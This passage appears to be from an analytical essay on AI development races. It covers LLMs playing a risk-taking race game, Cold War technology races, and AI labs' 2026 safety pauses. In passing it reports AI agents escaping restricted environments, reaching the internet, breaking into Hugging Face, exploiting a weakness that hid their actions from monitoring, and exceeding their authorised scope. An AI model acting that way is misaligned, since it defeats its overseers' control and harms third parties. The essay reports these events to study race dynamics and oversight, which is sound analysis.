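| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
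| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the maximum rose, as theory predicts, but still took far too many at 90 percent. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same averages as people, but its individual races looked different and its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. In a statistical model of choices, that move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe only 22 percent of the time in the first five rounds.

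Claude Opus 5 came closest to an equilibrium. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate was 33 percent, so it must rarely have chosen Unsafe at 60 percent either. This pattern matches the equilibrium that is best for both players at each level of risk in the simpler game without copying. However, two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they can coordinate on mutual safety much more easily than strangers or rival companies with different systems.

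Individual models also varied less than people. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, partly because the comparison is between 340 different people and 60 records of a single model. The seven models differed widely from one another, with average Unsafe play in those rounds ranging from 17 to 83 percent.

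Instructions had a much larger effect than anything measured in people. The prompt gave the company's executive one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the lowest to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company could therefore change how such an agent races by rewording one sentence of its prompt.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its choices shifted by up to 34 percentage points when the researchers retold the same game as a different story and labelled the options P and Q instead of Safe and Unsafe. The larger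 models may well do better, but we can't tell from their choices alone whether they were pursuing the best payoff or reacting to the word "unsafe".

For races with three to five players, the researchers used only the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals, although the imitation model predicts that safe play survives in larger races only when the risk is higher. The result is a poor test of that prediction, because players share a fixed income in each round, so adding players also makes safety less rewarding. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point per round with two players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

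GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. Under the more risk-seeking descriptions the order reversed, and at the highest levels it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. The researchers suspect the order reversed because players who have already chosen Unsafe more often are more likely to be in front. The same problem affects the human results on race position, because leads were not randomly assigned.

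## Evidence from past technology races and today's AI companies

In an experiment, researchers can set the rules and the starting positions. Nobody can do this in a real race, so an observer has to infer capabilities, luck and enmity from what the rivals did. Emery-Xu and colleagues try this with twentieth-century weapons and space programmes. They sort four cases by how much risk the lagging state took:

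| What the laggard knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its own capability only | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Both capabilities | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

They use the atomic bomb separately, to illustrate decisiveness.

### The atomic bomb

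In the model, rivals take less care as a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing on nuclear fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and in 1945 went ahead with the first test, Trinity, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

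The sequence fits, but enmity rose at the same time as decisiveness, because the United States entered the war in December 1941. Only the product of the two matters for level teams, so either could explain the change. The Trinity test is a poor example of racing. Germany had surrendered two months earlier and no other rival was close to a bomb, so the model would predict full safety. The war with Japan better explains the hurry.

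Publication is also a doubtful measure of safety, since a physicist who publishes gives away a lead but doesn't make the bomb any safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give inconsistent dates, saying that scientists published major results as late as 1942 but concealed them from around 1940. American physicists did begin withholding fission papers in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped.

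In a 2023 manuscript, Emery-Xu and colleagues also report Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They say the remark comes from a letter to President Roosevelt, who died in 1945, but they cite a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*. The remark supports a simpler explanation than decisiveness, that the Allies overestimated their rival.

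### Missiles and satellites

The prediction for the missile race is that a state takes more risk when it thinks it is weak and can't see its rival's capability. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

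By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Some of those missiles may reflect earlier orders, but fear of being behind can't easily explain the whole programme. Domestic politics, Air Force ambitions and the wish for a force that could survive a first strike fit the later years better. The number of missiles also doesn't measure how carefully anyone developed them.

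The two versions of the paper explain Soviet behaviour differently. In the manuscript, Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed missiles more slowly. In the journal article, they exaggerated their strength in the hope that the United States would give up. The article's account resembles the bluff described earlier, in which a team that wrongly believes it is far behind takes less care. In that account, however, the United States acted on the belief that the gap was large, and a large gap is supposed to produce low risk when both capabilities are known.

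That low-risk prediction doesn't always follow from the model. In the earlier example with a decisiveness of 5, a laggard known to be a full unit behind took less care than a team level with its rival, although the overall risk was lower. The treaty members, such as Argentina and Brazil, stayed out of the race, which the model doesn't allow.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik to argue that rivals cut safety when they learn they are close. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, then sped it up after the Soviet launch in October 1957. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite, the Army's Explorer 1, reached orbit in January 1958. Explorer 1 was not part of the delayed Vanguard project that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss.

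By then the race to launch the first satellite was over, so the United States could not have been cutting corners to win it. It was entering a new race, partly for prestige. Sputnik had also flown on a rocket developed to carry nuclear warheads, which gave the United States a reason to hurry however close the two programmes were. A failed satellite launch also did little harm to the other side, so this case lacks the shared disaster that is central to the model.

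### South Africa and the choice of cases

South Africa illustrates the opposite prediction, that a state close to a capable leader takes less risk if neither knows the size of the gap between them. South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, then dismantled them. No rival responded with a programme of its own. The bombs were simple fission devices, although Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear.

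The gap here looks large, since the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads, many of them far more advanced. South Africa's neighbours could not have built a bomb quickly even if they had known about the programme, so secrecy wasn't needed to prevent a race. Secrecy did protect South Africa from sanctions, and the country decided to dismantle its weapons as the Cold War was ending and white minority rule was about to end.

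Emery-Xu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations. They chose one for each combination of gap and information, and they knew how each had turned out. A test would need a list of races selected by a fixed rule, with the gaps and information states coded by people who didn't know how much risk each side took. Even then, there are few comparable races.

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which the manuscript mentions only in its introduction, is a better match for the model. Its capabilities were secret, and an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 (the manuscript says 1982) killed dozens of people who had nothing to do with the work. Soviet biologists said they had favoured performance over safety because they feared the United States was catching up. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so a state can evidently race against a rival that has already stopped.

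### Measuring the gap between AI developers

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese companies is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The models use a different unit for the gap, which in the basic game equals what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

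Suppose a developer leads by two months. If taking every precaution would delay it by two months, the gap is 1, and in a race without luck the leader can be fully safe without falling behind. If the delay would be a year, the gap is 0.17, and at an enmity of 0.9 the leader's safety effort is only 0.19. Nobody has published how many months full safety would take, so a two-month lead could produce either result.

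Public rankings also measure performance rather than capability. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An observer who measured the lead by public release dates would have mistaken Anthropic's caution for a lack of capability.

Counting how often the lead changes would be of limited help, because in the logistic contest a team's chance of winning depends on decisiveness multiplied by its lead in performance. A team that wins 59 percent of the time could have a lead of 0.36 in a race with a decisiveness of 1, or a lead of 0.036 in one with a decisiveness of 10. Release schedules also complicate the count, since a new model can take first place simply by being newer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and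 November 18, 2026, and claimed first place on a coding index for the last one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A delay of a given length also gives up more progress when AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year before.

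### Proxies for decisiveness and enmity

Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify and suggest looking at how certain the racers sound. Racers who expect rapid progress or think they know the key technical facts probably believe the race is decisive. By this measure, Anthropic seems to believe it is. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

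This is weak evidence, because a company raising money has reason to make its main plan sound essential, and securities law encourages it to list every danger. Certainty about progress also doesn't imply decisiveness, because a small lead could be worth little even if everyone were sure that AI will improve quickly.

The share price may not be a better measure of whether small leads decide the race. If they do, a delay should lower the price, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its latest delay. Tech Trenches points out, though, that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes. Investors may also have known about the delay already, since the October filing mentioned one of more than a month.

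Enmity has even poorer proxies. Leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026 (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, its direct competitor, up to $120.5 billion for computing power (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). The contract gives SpaceXAI a stake in Anthropic's ability to pay, so it may lower enmity a little. But even bitter rivals trade when both profit, and leaders give up almost nothing by endorsing a slower pace.

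Enmity also depends on the rival. Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A single value of η for all of Anthropic's competitors would not capture this difference.

### What developers reveal about safety returns

Estimating the returns to safety spending requires knowing how much a developer spent on safety and how much its disaster risk fell. The companies' announcements describe delays, new rules and staff moves, but mostly give neither figure. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, but without a total we can't tell what share of its effort this is.

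OpenAI has given an unusually clear account of how much training time it gave up for security and what it gained. In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and that it fixed the weaknesses.

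The number of weaknesses fixed doesn't measure how many remain. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several others, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

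### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. Reuters reported in September that the company had dropped an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

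On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would allow better alignment and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

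Not all of this is safety effort as the race models define it. Protecting the weights prevents misuse by thieves, but it also stops rivals from copying the AI system, so even a purely selfish racer might delay training to protect them.

Other leaders made similar calls that day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposed global pact to keep humans in control. Yet Congress had passed no new law since the September calls, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

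On December 3 the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Google's releases are consistent with the earlier prediction that the accord won't slow the race, but that prediction had not been tested much because the audits had not begun.

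Google's releases don't show that it rejected a slower pace, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader may wait while the firm behind races to catch up. The two companies' conduct could fit that equilibrium if Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead, but it looks more like ordinary racing if Google was ahead. Outsiders can't tell from the public models which company was ahead.

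### Four explanations for the same restraint

The basic game shows how little conduct alone reveals. Let C be the extra cost of a disaster, as before, and let f be an outside penalty for each unit of safety a team gives up, such as a fine or lost customers. Repeating the earlier balance of gain and cost for two level teams gives

s = min(1, (2(1 + C) + 4f) / (ηm))

All the following races produce a safety effort of 0.8:

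| Main reason for care | Decisiveness m | Enmity η | Extra cost of disaster C | Outside penalty f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck matters a lot | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The rivals are less hostile | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The teams fear a disaster more | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outsiders punish carelessness | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At any of these values, a team may refrain from cutting safety if it expects its rival to match every cut, because cutting would then give it no lead.

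There is some evidence for each explanation in 2026. Anthropic's IPO filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, which suggests high perceived risk. The same concern could also affect races between governments. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China that starts as a prisoner's dilemma ending in mutual sabotage, and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could make cooperation possible.

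If decisiveness is low, a six-week delay would put a company at little disadvantage. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", which counts against this explanation, but he has an interest in presenting it as a sacrifice. A company might also benefit directly from caution. Amodei writes that job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and that competitors then take more interest in those practices.

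The quick endorsements in September suggest that the companies hoped the others would reciprocate. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic would not pace development alone, although it had already chosen to delay training. The absence of a formal agreement is weak evidence about whether the companies want one, because an agreement could expose them to antitrust claims. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies within a week of the September calls, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down.

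Outside pressure was also strong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and that a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. OpenAI's September pause followed a specific failure, so fear of a worse accident and fear of regulators would both have been reasons to pause.

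Data on how decisions change with circumstances could separate the explanations better than a longer list of pauses.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived risk | Pauses lengthen when private tests look worse, even if rivals carry on | Internal risk estimates written before each decision |
| Low decisiveness | The company expects to lose little from a month's delay | Internal forecasts of lost customers, staff and research lead |
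| Expected reciprocity | A pause ends early if rivals don't follow | Verified training dates and computing use at every company |
| Outside pressure | Restraint follows investigations and favours steps the public can see | Dates of decisions and contacts with regulators, including for unannounced pauses |

An incident that affects only one company would be especially useful evidence. If its rivals privately became more careful after learning of it, a likely reason would be that they saw more risk. If they sped up to exploit the affected company's delay, that would suggest that small leads matter in the race. But a public incident also alerts regulators to every company, so the comparison would need private decisions made before the news came out.

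At present outsiders can't check even the basic dates. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November training date or will see when training starts. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, could record both. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are giving these evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Telling these explanations apart requires training plans and estimates of rivals' progress, which are among the records a company has most reason to withhold.
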